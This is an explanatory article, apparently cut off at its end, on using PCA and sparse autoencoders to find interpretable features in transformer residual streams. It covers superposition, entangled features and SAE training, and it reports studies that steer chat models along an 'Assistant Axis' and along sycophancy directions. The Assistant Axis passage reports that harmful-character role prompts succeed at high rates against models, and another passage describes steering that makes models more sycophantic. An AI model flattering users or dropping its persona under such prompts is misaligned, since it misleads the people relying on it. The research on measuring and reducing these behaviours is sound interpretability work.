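# Sparse autoencoders and PCA for finding interpretable features in transformer residual streams, and how entangled features limit them

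## What a residual stream holds, and what it means for features to be entangled

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and principal component analysis (PCA) are methods for breaking the internal state of a neural network into parts that a person can interpret. Researchers apply both to transformers, the kind of network behind today's large language models. PCA returns a set of perpendicular directions, ranked by how much the network's activity varies along each. An SAE is a separate, small neural network that learns a much larger set of directions and rebuilds the transformer's activity from a few of them at a time. Researchers hope that each direction will stand for one concept, such as "this text is French". How close either method comes to this depends a good deal on how the transformer stores its concepts.

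### The running sum

A language model first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a vector for each one, the embedding. These vectors then go through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information from one token's position to another's, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each position separately through a bank of simple units, the neurons. Neither part replaces the vector it receives. It computes an output and adds it on. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream:

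x = embedding + the outputs of every attention part and MLP so far

The residual stream holds one activation vector, x, for each token at each layer. This vector is a list of d numbers, where d is several hundred in small models and can reach tens of thousands in large ones. After the last layer, the model turns x into scores for the possible next tokens.

Those d numbers hold the combined output of many more than d neurons. An MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so halfway through a 50-layer model, a hundred times more neurons than dimensions have already written to the stream. Whatever a layer adds stays there until a later layer cancels it, and Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some neurons and attention heads cancel earlier output in this way.

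The plus signs do not mean that the whole model behaves additively. The note *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* works through what happens when a researcher adds a vector v to the stream at one layer. Several layers later, the stream has not simply shifted by v, because the MLPs and normalisation steps in between are nonlinear and their contributions have changed too. Directions in the stream may still be useful for studying what the model does, but only experiments can establish that.

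### Directions rather than axes

The d individual numbers should have no particular meaning. Every layer reads from the stream through one matrix and writes back through another, so if the stream is rotated and all those matrices are rotated to match, the model computes exactly the same function in different coordinates. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) applied a random rotation to a 200-million-parameter model, after removing a small dependence on the axes from its normalisation step. The rotation changed the model's loss by less than the ordinary variation between training runs.

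Trained models still keep some trace of their axes. In the same study, 20 to 60 of a typical layer's 1,280 coordinates sometimes took extreme values. Elhage and colleagues suspect that Adam, the standard training algorithm, causes these outliers because it rescales its updates coordinate by coordinate, but they don't consider the question settled. When they trained models with the stream rotated away from the axes used inside the layers, the outliers disappeared from the stream and performance stayed the same. The outliers therefore look like a side effect of training, but they still matter because a few huge values can dominate any statistic based on variance.

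Even if the individual axes of the residual stream have no meaning, other directions in it might. The best-known evidence comes from word embeddings, where taking the vector for "king", subtracting "man" and adding "woman" gives a vector close to "queen". The linear representation hypothesis is the more general claim that networks represent properties of their input as directions in activation space. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong form, in which every feature is a direction, from a weak form, in which some are. The strong form has counterexamples. The weak form is nearly impossible to refute, and finding a direction for one concept in one model doesn't guarantee that the same will work for another concept or model.

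The answer can also depend on how the researcher defines the feature. Lee and colleagues recount an experiment on a model trained to predict moves in the board game Othello. Linear probes, which are classifiers that take a weighted sum of an activation, identified whether the stone on a square was black or white with only 62 to 75% accuracy. When the researchers redefined the target as "my stone" or "your stone", accuracy rose to 99%. The activations already contained the board state, but the first definition didn't match how the model represented it.

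The usual mathematical model adds one more assumption, sparsity. It writes an activation as

x = a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + … + aₙfₙ

where fⱼ is the direction of feature j and aⱼ is how strongly that feature is present. Almost all of the aⱼ are zero on any given input. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, illustrate it with the headline "Djokovic Overwhelms Nadal for the Wimbledon Title". The active features might include tennis, each of the two players, a championship match, an event in England and a decisive victory. Cats and algebraic geometry get a coefficient of zero. The full set of directions is the dictionary, and n, its size, can far exceed d.

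Recovering n coefficients from d numbers is normally impossible when n is larger than d. Sparsity makes it possible, provided the directions are spread out enough. Peng and colleagues prove a stronger result. If an exact sparse dictionary exists, and the inputs activate every combination of features, then any smaller dictionary that is also exact must use at least twice as many directions on some input. This gives "the right" dictionary a definite meaning. The condition about combinations is demanding, though, because some combinations never occur, such as a golden retriever that is not a dog.

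### More features than dimensions

Researchers began to look beyond individual neurons for features because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated concepts, while a monosemantic neuron responds to one. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a vision model that fires for the faces of cats and the fronts of cars, and another in a small language model that fires for academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. As an indication of how common such neurons are, the essay *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* reports that when GPT-4 wrote short explanations for the roughly 307,000 neurons of GPT-2, only 5,203 of the explanations captured more than half of the neuron's variance.

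Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, proposed that networks represent more features than they have dimensions, and called this superposition. A space of d dimensions has room for only d mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of *almost* perpendicular ones grows exponentially with d. The price is interference. To read off feature i, take the dot product of x with fᵢ, assuming all directions have length one:

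fᵢ · x = aᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ aⱼ (fᵢ · fⱼ)

The sum on the right is interference from every other active feature whose direction overlaps with fᵢ. A network can spread this interference across features but cannot remove it. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), the squared overlaps over all ordered pairs of n directions in d dimensions add up to at least n(n − d)/d.

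The toy models were built to test whether that tradeoff ever occurs in a trained network. Elhage and colleagues generated inputs with 20 artificial features, each zero with some fixed probability and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. Each feature counted for less in the loss than the one before. The network had to compress the 20 values into five dimensions and then reconstruct them. One version of the network was purely linear, and the other ended in a ReLU, a function that turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest unchanged.

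The linear version always kept the five most important features and dropped the other fifteen, much as PCA would. The ReLU version did the same when features were active most of the time. As the features grew sparser, it began to represent extra ones, at first in pairs pointing in exactly opposite directions. In a smaller experiment with five features in two dimensions, the model represented two perpendicular features when all were dense, four features in opposite pairs at 80% sparsity, and all five in a pentagon at 90%. So sparsity and one mild nonlinearity are enough for training to produce superposition. Elhage and colleagues cautioned that it is very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks, and some later studies of neurons dispute how much superposition language models contain.

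The role of the ReLU is clearest in the smallest possible case, which Shi and colleagues work out in full. Take two features that are each 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, independently, and store both in a single number:

x = a₁ − a₂

The first feature can be read as ReLU(x) and the second as ReLU(−x). If only the first is active, x is 1, and if only the second is active, x is −1. Both readings are correct in either case. The scheme fails only when both features are active, because then x is 0 and both seem absent. That happens with probability p², and the readout recovers a share 1 − p/(1 − p) of each feature's variance. This is 89% at p = 0.1 and 99% at p = 0.01, and it approaches 100% as the features become rarer. The best linear readout recovers exactly half at every p, because half the variance of x always comes from the other feature.

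A poor score from a linear probe therefore does not show that a feature is missing. PCA computes its coefficients linearly, while a standard SAE applies a linear map followed by a ReLU, and this nonlinearity may let it recover features stored this way.

### Checking a decomposition without an answer key

In a toy model the experimenter knows the true features. In a language model nobody does, and researchers fall back on indirect tests. The commonest is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU). Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, define it as

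FVU = E‖x − x̂‖² / E‖x − x̄‖²

where x̂ is the reconstruction, x̄ is the average activation, and E is an average over tokens. Zero means perfect reconstruction, and 1 means no better than guessing the average every time. Because the measure weights each direction by its variance, one very large direction can decide the score almost by itself.

FVU measures how well a set of directions reconstructs the activations, but not whether the model uses those directions. Ablation tests use by overwriting part of the model's activity with zeros, or with its average value, and observing how the output changes. Activation patching is more selective because the replacement values come from a run on a different input. In an example from *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024), the experimenter saves activations from "The Louvre is in" and inserts some of them into a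 run on "The Colosseum is in". If the prediction moves from Rome towards Paris, those activations carry information about the landmark. Zeroing the activations instead could also have damaged anything else stored there, including the fact that the sentence is in English.

### Four kinds of entanglement

Features are entangled when an analyst cannot isolate each one from the others. Entanglement can have several causes, and a method that addresses one may not help with another.

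Features are geometrically entangled when their directions overlap, which superposition makes unavoidable. Suppose the directions for French text and for cooking have a dot product of 0.2. An English recipe that activates cooking at strength 5 will then register as French at strength 1. A ReLU with a suitable threshold can filter that out if few features are active together, but when too many are active, no method can recover them. Shi and colleagues describe three directions in a plane at 120 degrees to one another. Any one feature can be recovered perfectly when it is active alone, but if all three are equally active, the vectors cancel to zero, and no decoder can distinguish that input from one with no active features.

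Texts that mention December often mention Christmas, so the two features tend to be active together whatever their directions are. In practice the correlation affects the directions too. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, trained small autoencoders on records of which of 10,000 common words occur in passages of text. Under tight compression, or with a penalty on large weights, related words ended up with directions close together. The resulting interference helped, because a passage containing "December" raised the reconstructed value for "Christmas", which was usually correct. The standard account of superposition instead treats interference as noise, which a network limits by keeping directions apart. PCA tends to combine features that fire together and point in similar directions into shared components. If two features always occur together,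 no method could separate them from that data, as Peng and colleagues point out.

Some features are correlated because one implies the other. Every golden retriever is a dog, but many dogs are not golden retrievers, so the specific "child" feature never fires without the general "parent". *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) builds on a geometric picture of this, in which one direction records whether the concept "dog" is present and the breeds sit at different points of a small subspace. A vector that encodes "corgi" must then also encode "dog". *Tree SAE* (2026) reports that firing patterns must show the parent active whenever the child is, but that this test is too weak to identify such pairs. A feature that fires on nearly every input would pass as the parent of almost every other feature.

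Some features need several dimensions. Days of the week, for example, form a cycle, which a single direction can't represent because it has two ends. Lee and colleagues list studies that found days and months arranged in circles in GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B, and others that found numbers on a spiral. These findings are the counterexamples to the strong hypothesis. But a circle doesn't quite prove that a feature is two-dimensional, because it could also come from a dozen correlated features. Prieto and colleagues trained an autoencoder on their 10,000 words, with each month as a separate input feature. When they applied PCA to the twelve directions the network had learned for the months, they found a circle. It arose because months close together in the calendar tend to appear in the same texts, and PCA on the raw word data gave much the same circle.

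### Rotation without entanglement

Polysemantic neurons can arise without superposition, though they are often cited as evidence of it. Suppose two features lie on perpendicular axes, one per neuron. If both are rotated by 45 degrees, each neuron responds to both features. The feature directions are still perpendicular, so the features don't interfere, and rotating back restores the original arrangement. Shi and colleagues, following Prieto's group, therefore define superposition by the overlap between feature directions, which rotation doesn't change, rather than by what neurons respond to.

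Neurons can also become polysemantic without superposition. Bricken and colleagues ruled superposition out by training models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, and the neurons were still polysemantic. They explain this with a small calculation. Suppose four mutually exclusive features each predict a different next token, and the model has a single on-off neuron. The average loss is about 0.8 if the neuron fires for only one feature and about 0.7 if it fires for two, so training favours a neuron that fires for two.

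The transformer architecture gives the residual stream's axes no special status, so we should expect individual coordinates to respond to a mixture of concepts, and finding such coordinates is not evidence of entanglement. In a d-dimensional stream, some rotation of the axes would separate any set of up to d perpendicular features, but no rotation can separate more than d features.

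## What principal component analysis computes, finds and mixes up

PCA rotates the residual stream's axes, using only how the activations vary to select one of infinitely many possible rotations. It needs no labels, and the researcher chooses only how many directions to keep.

### The algorithm

Suppose a researcher has collected N activations, x₁ to x_N, from one layer of a model. PCA then takes four steps.

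1. Centring: compute the average activation x̄ and subtract it from each of the N vectors.
2. Covariance: form the d × d matrix S = (1/N) Σᵢ (xᵢ − x̄)(xᵢ − x̄)ᵀ. Its diagonal holds the variance of each coordinate, and every other entry records how far two coordinates rise and fall together.
3. Eigenvectors: find the unit vectors u that S stretches or shrinks without turning, so that Su = λu. The number λ, called the eigenvalue, is the variance of the activations along u.
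4. Truncation: rank the eigenvectors by eigenvalue and keep the first k.

These k directions are the principal components. They rebuild an activation as

x̂ = x̄ + z₁u₁ + … + zₖuₖ, where zⱼ = uⱼ · (x − x̄)

The FVU is then the sum of the discarded eigenvalues divided by the sum of all eigenvalues. No other linear reconstruction from k directions has a lower FVU on the same data.

*Directional Nonlinear Principal Components* (2026) gives an equivalent definition that is easier to picture. PC1 is the direction along which the data vary most, and each later component is the direction of greatest variance perpendicular to all the earlier ones. Since the variance is the same along u and −u, the sign of a component has no meaning.

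Without centring, S measures spread around zero rather than around the average activation, and PC1 tends to point towards that average. *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction*, a blog post with PCA plots of GPT-2 and LLaMA, skips centring to keep the origin in place.

### Two features in, a sum and a difference out

A case with only two features shows what PCA does to entangled ones. Let their directions f₁ and f₂ have length one and cosine c. Let their strengths a₁ and a₂ each have variance v, with correlation r between them. The activation is x = a₁f₁ + a₂f₂, and its covariance matrix is

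S = v[f₁f₁ᵀ + f₂f₂ᵀ + r(f₁f₂ᵀ + f₂f₁ᵀ)]

Multiplying S by the sum and by the difference of the two directions gives

S(f₁ + f₂) = v(1 + c)(1 + r)(f₁ + f₂)

S(f₁ − f₂) = v(1 − c)(1 − r)(f₁ − f₂)

Both are eigenvectors. So the principal components are the normalised sum and difference of the two features, and c and r affect only the eigenvalues:

| Cosine c | Correlation r | Eigenvalues | Share of variance |
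|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1.5v and 0.5v | 75% and 25% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 1.5v and 0.5v | 75% and 25% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.25v and 0.25v | 90% and 10% |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.75v and 0.75v | 50% and 50% |
| 0 | 0 | v and v | 50% and 50% |

Suppose the features are French text and cooking. In the first row, the model stores them in overlapping directions, but they appear together in the texts no more often than chance would predict. In the second row, the directions are perpendicular, but the texts include many French recipes. PCA returns the same result for both: a first component that rises with either feature, a second that contrasts them, and a 75/25 split of the variance. Swapping c and r leaves the formula unchanged, so overlap and correlation can't be distinguished from the covariance alone.

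The activations themselves do differ between the two rows. If the features are sparse, many inputs contain just one of them, and the activations for those inputs lie along that feature's line. The two lines meet at 60 degrees in the first row and at 90 degrees in the second. A method based on the shape of the cloud of activations could use this difference, but PCA uses only the variances and covariances.

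PCA recovers the two features exactly if they are perpendicular and uncorrelated and have unequal variances. If the variances are equal, as in the last row, it can fail even though the features aren't entangled. The two eigenvalues are then equal, so PCA can return any pair of perpendicular directions in the plane, not just the feature directions.

### Ties, right angles and variance

In *The curse of isotropy* (2023), Szwagier and Pennec show what happens when eigenvalues are equal. They drew 25 samples from the same round two-dimensional Gaussian and ran PCA on each. The components pointed in widely different directions from sample to sample. More data would not have made them agree, because the true eigenvalues were equal. In practice, sampling error always makes the computed eigenvalues differ slightly, so PCA returns a definite answer and most users never notice the problem.

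Szwagier and Pennec compare a model in which two neighbouring eigenvalues differ with a simpler one in which they are equal, and keep the simpler one unless the data justify the extra parameters. With 1,000 samples, they treat the two as equal if the smaller is less than 21% below the larger. This threshold depends on the number of samples but not on the number of dimensions, and is about 39% for 171 samples. They applied the test to a range of classical datasets, and all but one had at least one pair of eigenvalues too close to separate. Some of these pairs were among the largest, which are the ones people usually interpret.

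Their remedy is to interpret tied components together, as a subspace. In one experiment, they took 500 small patches from photographs of flowers. The first five components did not look particularly interpretable individually, but when grouped into a plane and a three-dimensional space, they covered broad light-and-dark patterns at different orientations. A researcher can also rotate the components within such a subspace to meet a further criterion, such as making each one depend on few coordinates.

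Requiring the components to be perpendicular causes trouble even when there are no ties. In the first row of the table, the features are 60 degrees apart and the components are 90 degrees apart, so at most one component could match a feature. Neither does, since PC1 is 30 degrees from both features and PC2 is 60 degrees from both. Each later component must be perpendicular to all the earlier ones, so a mixture in PC1 constrains every component after it. PCA also returns at most d components, which is too few to list the features of a model that uses superposition.

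PCA also ranks components by variance. *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* points out that this assumes variance corresponds to meaningful structure, which may be false. A few massive activations, often at the first token, can determine PC1 and hide everything else. Even without such outliers, the largest variation may not be the kind a researcher cares about. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) gives an illustrative example in which PC1 of the activations is nearly perpendicular to the direction along which the behaviour of interest varies.

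### Dense and correlated features against sparse ones

Elhage and colleagues also ran their toy models on correlated features, at different levels of sparsity. They gave a network two dimensions in which to store six features, grouped into three pairs. The two features in a pair were always active on the same inputs, but their strengths were independent.

When each feature was active on less than about 5% of inputs, the network used superposition, arranging all six directions in a hexagon with the members of each pair side by side. One pair merged into a single direction when features were active on 5 to 15% of inputs, two pairs at 15 to 20%, and all three at 25 to 50%. For a merged pair, the network keeps the first principal component, (a + b)/√2, and discards the second, (a − b)/√2, so it no longer records which member was stronger. Above about 50%, the solution was equivalent to PCA. Elhage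 and colleagues conclude that PCA becomes the better strategy as features become more correlated, and superposition as they become sparser.

Prieto and colleagues think this contrast comes partly from the experimental setup. In the 2022 experiments, every principal component carried significant variance, so dropping any of them lost information. Real text has many features whose variation falls mostly within a few dimensions, so a few components can rebuild all of them. Prieto and colleagues tested this with twelve artificial features, correlated as if they were neighbours on a ring. A linear autoencoder learned the top principal components, as the theory predicts. A ReLU autoencoder learned the same structure with fewer than six dimensions, but switched to pairs of opposite directions with six to ten. They therefore describe PCA as a form of superposition in which interference between correlated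 features helps reconstruction. This makes PCA more useful for compression than the earlier result suggests, but it doesn't help identify features, because a component that helps rebuild all twelve doesn't single out any of them.

Elhage and colleagues also found a reason to expect PCA to do better on a narrow slice of data. They had a network compress two sets of ten features into ten dimensions, with the features in each set always active together. The network gave the features within each set nearly perpendicular directions, and the directions that overlapped belonged to features in different sets. If language models do the same, text that activates only one set will show little superposition, and PCA may be sound there even though it isn't in general. But perpendicular features that are active together can still end up in shared components (second row of the table), so PCA may find the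 right subspace without finding the individual features in it.

### The Assistant Axis

The more convincing uses of PCA on language models start from data chosen to vary in one respect. Marks and Tegmark's *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), an early example, uses PCA to plot true and false statements. More recent studies often also average over many responses before running PCA, so that differences in topic and wording largely cancel.

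In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (January 2026) used this approach to study the characters that a chat model can adopt. They worked with three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. For each of 275 roles, such as editor, jester and ghost, they wrote five instructions to play the role and paired each with the same 240 questions, which gave 1,200 responses per role. A second model classified each response as playing the role fully, partly or not at all. The researchers then averaged the residual stream, usually at the middle layer, over all the tokens of the responses that played the role fully or partly. They averaged the two groups separately, so one role could yield two vectors.

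This produced 377 to 463 role vectors per model. Four principal components explained 70% of the variance among these vectors in Gemma, compared with eight in Qwen and 19 in Llama. But variation among role averages is a small part of the variation in the residual stream. On 18,777 responses from ordinary chats, the role components explained between 19.4% and 33.6% of the variance. Lu and colleagues think the rest probably concerns the content and syntax of the response.

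PC1 had fantastical characters such as bard, ghost and leviathan at one end and evaluator, reviewer and consultant at the other. The correlation between any two of the three models' orderings of roles along PC1 was above 0.92. Later components were less consistent across models. On PC2, the correlation between Qwen and Llama was still 0.89, with roles like hive and swarm opposite roles like teenager and amateur, but Gemma's PC2 was different. On PC3, the correlation between Qwen and Llama was only 0.56. The researchers named the components from the roles at each end, and they put question marks after their labels for PC3.

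They suspected that PC1 measured similarity to the model's default character, the helpful Assistant. To check, they recorded the model answering the same questions without a role and projected its average activation onto the top ten components. On a scale where 0 and 1 mark the most extreme roles, the Assistant was within 0.03 of one end of PC1 and at least 0.27 from either end of each of the other nine components. When they repeated the analysis with 240 character traits in place of roles, PC1 again had Assistant-like traits, such as calm and methodical, at one end.

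For their main experiments on behaviour, Lu and colleagues used the Assistant Axis instead of PC1. They computed it by subtracting the average of all the fully played roles from the average default activation. Its cosine with PC1 was above 0.71 at the middle layer of every model, which means the angle between them was less than 45 degrees. That is close in a space of thousands of dimensions, where random directions are almost perpendicular, but the two vectors are not interchangeable.

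The researchers then steered the models by adding a multiple of a vector to the residual stream while each model ran. Steering away from the Assistant made all three models more likely to take on a new identity. When the researchers told Qwen to act as a debugger and asked its name, it normally answered "Qwen". Under steering, it answered that it was Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. Stronger steering often produced mystical or theatrical prose. Steering towards the Assistant made the models less likely to comply with harmful requests paired with instructions to play a harmful character. Without steering, these prompts succeeded 65 to 89% of the time.

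A gentler intervention only stops the activation from moving too far from the Assistant end. For an axis v and a threshold τ, it replaces each activation h by

h − v · min(h · v − τ, 0)

The formula raises the projection h · v to τ if it is below τ and otherwise leaves it unchanged. Applying it to eight layers of Qwen and 16 of Llama reduced harmful responses by nearly 60% without lowering performance on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence.

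When Lu and colleagues repeated the experiments with PC1, steering had similar effects, but the threshold method prevented fewer harmful responses. In Llama 3.1 70B, an earlier version of one of the models, PC1 did not clearly separate Assistant-like roles from the others. The researchers therefore recommend the contrast vector, which is the difference between two averages. PCA was valuable for discovering the axis, which nobody had labelled in advance, but the contrast vector was more reliable once they knew what they were looking for.

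### What PC1 means depends on the collection

PC1 is the direction along which a particular set of vectors varies most, so its meaning can change with the set. *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (2026) ran PCA on 385 trait vectors from another model. PC1 explained 37% of their variance and concerned intellectual refinement and competence, while PC2 explained 22% and concerned interpersonal warmth. In Lu and colleagues' list of 240 traits, PC1 ran from conscientious to impulsive.

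With emotions, PC1 usually separates pleasant from unpleasant ones, a dimension psychologists call valence. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (Hollowell, 2026) repeated an earlier study of Claude Sonnet 4.5, using Gemma 2 27B instead. Hollowell averaged activations over 205,200 short stories to get one vector for each of 171 emotions. PC1 explained 26.7% of the variance and correlated at 0.72 with human ratings of valence. PC2 explained 13.4% and correlated at 0.67 with arousal, the difference between calm and excited states. PC2's eigenvalue is 50% smaller than PC1's, and Szwagier and Pennec's formula requires a gap of only 39% with 171 samples, so PC1 is unlikely to be an arbitrary mixture of the two components.

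Arousal was less stable, appearing only with the full set of emotions and in late layers, and Hollowell does not count it as replicated. *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* (2026) reports a similar difference. PC1 alone correlated at 0.89 with the model's own ratings of valence, while arousal was spread across several later components, none of which isolated it. A weighted combination of components, fitted to the ratings, recovered arousal with a correlation of 0.87.

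Even a well-tested axis may apply only to the kind of text used to compute it. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) computed a separate Assistant Axis in Qwen3-32B for each of 30 languages other than English. Their cosines with the English axis averaged 0.743 and ranged from 0.911 for Spanish down to 0.378 for Swahili. Noise is unlikely to explain the low Swahili figure, because the axes from two independent Swahili runs had a cosine of 0.886. An intervention calibrated on English conversations may therefore work less well in other languages.

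### Using labels to choose a component

If the largest component isn't the one a researcher wants, labels can help to pick another. In *Steering the Language Axis* (2026), Srivastav looked for directions that control which language a model writes in. The study used last-token activations from 10,000 to 20,000 pairs of sentences with the same meaning in two languages. Srivastav kept the top 150 principal components and used the language labels to choose the one that best separated the two languages, whatever its rank.

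Steering along the chosen component changed the output language in models from four families, with roughly 1 to 27 billion parameters. In one test on Qwen 3.5-2B, it turned English output into text that was 99.4% Chinese characters. A random vector of the same length produced only 2.7%, so the effect depended on the vector's direction and not just its length. On 200 multiple-choice science questions, moderate steering made the model reason in Chinese 98% of the time but lowered its accuracy from 92% to 80.5%, mostly because it failed to give an answer in the required format. At a higher strength, it never gave a valid answer.

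Srivastav also removed the component while a model was writing Chinese. Removing it in early and middle layers had little effect, and the share of Chinese characters stayed close to its usual 89%. Removing it at the last layer reduced the share to 17.6%. Srivastav concludes that the component is a useful part of a broader representation of language, but not the only place where the model stores information about language.

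PCA did better than a difference of averages in Srivastav's comparison, the opposite of Lu and colleagues' result. When both methods changed the activations by the same amount, the PCA direction switched Qwen 3.5-2B from English to Chinese in 24.5% of cases, compared with 11.2% for the difference of averages. From Chinese to English, the figures were 47.5% and 25.2%. The comparison covered only one model and one pair of languages, and Srivastav does not expect PCA to do better everywhere.

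PCA gave a messier result for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users whether or not they are right. In *PCA-guided Activation Scaling for Monotonic Bidirectional Control over LLM Sycophancy*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) built 200 pairs of prompts from multiple-choice questions. Both prompts in a pair contained a user's opinion and ended with "Answer: (A)". Option A was the answer the user favoured in one prompt and, in the other, the answer the model gave when no user had stated an opinion. They subtracted one activation from the other in each pair, centred the 200 differences and ran PCA on them, keeping the top 100 or 150 components depending on the model.

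The method controls the model by multiplying the part of each activation inside this subspace by β² and the rest by β. Raising β made three models more honest, and lowering it made them more sycophantic. The average rank correlation between β and honesty was 0.92, compared with 0.46 for the best of four other methods.

Chen and colleagues then looked at which words each of the top ten components promoted. One end promoted analytical words such as "reasoning" and "rationale", while the other promoted words of agreement such as "indeed" and "truly", mixed with unrelated code fragments such as "MockMvc" and ".DropDown". They concluded that the subspace contains noise as well as sycophancy.

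The centring step may be part of the reason. The difference for pair i is s + eᵢ, where s is the average shift from honest to sycophantic and eᵢ is what is specific to that pair. Centring removes s, and PCA then ranks the directions in which the pairs differ. The sycophancy direction remains only to the extent that the shift is larger in some pairs than in others. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* describes the extreme case, in which all the differences are identical, no variance remains and PC1 is undefined. The subspace was also very large for its data, since 200 centred differences can span at most 199 dimensions. Rescaling 100 or 150 of those dimensions can change a model's behaviour predictably without any one component representing sycophancy.

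## How a sparse autoencoder is built and trained

PCA cannot distinguish overlapping features from correlated ones because it uses only variances and covariances. A sparse autoencoder also uses the fact that most features are absent from most inputs, because its training favours reconstructing each activation from only a few directions.

### One activation, step by step

Suppose an SAE has m latents, where m is usually many times d. An activation x goes through four steps.

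1. Normalisation: the researcher divides all activations by one constant, so that their average squared length takes a standard value. Raw activations can differ in length by orders of magnitude between layers, and without this step the same training settings would not work for all of them.
2. Encoder: the SAE subtracts a learned offset, multiplies by a matrix and adds a bias for each latent, giving z = W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc. The m entries of z are the pre-activations, and each measures how well x matches one row of W_enc.
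3. Nonlinearity: a ReLU sets the negative entries to zero, giving the sparse code f = ReLU(z). A latent fires when its entry in f is above zero.
4. Decoder: the SAE rebuilds the activation as x̂ = b_dec + f₁d₁ + … + fₘdₘ, where dᵢ is the decoder direction of latent i.

PCA's reconstruction has the same form, with the average activation in place of b_dec. But an SAE's directions don't have to be perpendicular, there can be more than d of them, and which ones are used depends on the input.

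Training adjusts the matrices and biases to reduce a loss with two terms:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + … + fₘ)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, is the sum of the absolute values of the latent activations, multiplied by a coefficient λ that the researcher sets. Counting the active latents would measure sparsity more directly, but the count changes in jumps, so it provides no useful gradient for training.

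Training could bring the penalty close to zero without making the code any sparser, as Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues explain in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024). Halving fᵢ and doubling the length of dᵢ leaves the reconstruction unchanged but halves that latent's penalty, and this can be repeated. Bricken and colleagues prevented this by holding every decoder direction to length one. Anthropic's researchers later let the lengths vary and multiplied each fᵢ in the penalty by the length of dᵢ, so that rescaling no longer lowers the penalty. In *Circuits Updates* (2024), they call this probably the most important change to their training method.

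### Why sparsity can favour the true directions

The penalty favors the true dictionary over the PCA basis in the previous section's example, where the French and cooking directions are 60 degrees apart. If an input contains only French, at strength 1, the true dictionary uses one coefficient of 1. The PCA components lie 30 and 60 degrees from French, so their coefficients sum to cos 30° + cos 60° = 0.87 + 0.50 = 1.37. Both reconstruct the activation exactly, so reconstruction error alone would not favor either.

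| Active features | L1 cost, true directions | L1 cost, PCA basis |
|---|---|---|
| French alone | 1 | 1.37 |
| Cooking alone | 1 | 1.37 |
| Both, at equal strength | 2 | 1.73 |

For cooking alone, the coefficient on PC2 is negative. An SAE would need an extra latent pointing the opposite way, but the loss would be the same.

The PCA basis has a lower sparsity penalty when both features are active, because their sum lies exactly along PC1. If q is the share of active inputs that contain both features, the average penalty is 1 + q for the true directions and 1.37 + 0.37q for the PCA basis. The true directions therefore have the lower average penalty as long as q is below about 58%.

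The same calculation works for correlated perpendicular features, which PCA could not distinguish from the previous case. The L1 penalty in the PCA basis is then 1.41 whether one or both features are active, so the true directions have a lower average penalty when q is below 41%. Suppose the features are rare, either on or off, and have a correlation of 0.5. Each then appears in half the inputs that contain the other, so q is one third and the true directions have an average penalty of 1.33. The penalty is therefore lower for the true directions in both cases, but the margin is small when the features are perpendicular and correlated, and a stronger correlation would reverse the result.

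These comparisons involve only two dictionaries. A wider SAE could keep both true directions and add a third latent along PC1 for French recipes, which would reduce the penalty on those inputs from 2 to 1.73. The penalty therefore also encourages latents for common combinations of features.

### The encoder as a shortcut

Sparse dictionary learning is older than transformers. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trace it to Olshausen and Field, who in 1996 proposed learning the dictionary from unlabeled data. They worked with photographs of natural scenes, and many of the directions they learned resembled the edge detectors in the brain's visual cortex. In 2021, Yun and colleagues fitted one dictionary to all the layers of a transformer's residual stream. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable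 Features in Language Models*, took a similar approach but used an autoencoder and studied one layer at a time.

Classical sparse coding has no encoder. It alternates between searching for the best code for each input separately and improving the dictionary. Finding the best code with at most k active latents is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case efficiently. An SAE replaces the search with one matrix multiplication and a nonlinearity, so its code can be worse than the best one its dictionary allows. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (Mendoza-Smith, 2026) calls this shortfall the amortisation gap. A poor reconstruction may therefore come from the encoder rather than the dictionary. Orthogonal matching pursuit, a slower method, can narrow the gap. At each step, it adds the direction that best matches the remaining error, then refits the coefficients of all the directions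 chosen so far.

Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025), in *AbsTopK*, show that the usual encoders correspond to a single step of this search. Start with a code of all zeros and take one gradient step to reduce the reconstruction error. The result is a number uᵢ for each latent, the dot product of its direction with x − b_dec. A correction for sparsity follows, and its form depends on the penalty:

- An L1 penalty subtracts λ from every uᵢ and sets negative results to zero, which is a ReLU with a bias.
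- A penalty on the number of active latents keeps uᵢ unchanged if it is above √(2λ) and otherwise sets it to zero, which is a JumpReLU.
- A limit of k active latents keeps the k largest values, which is TopK.

An actual SAE then learns its encoder weights separately, which makes the single step more accurate.

### Shrinkage

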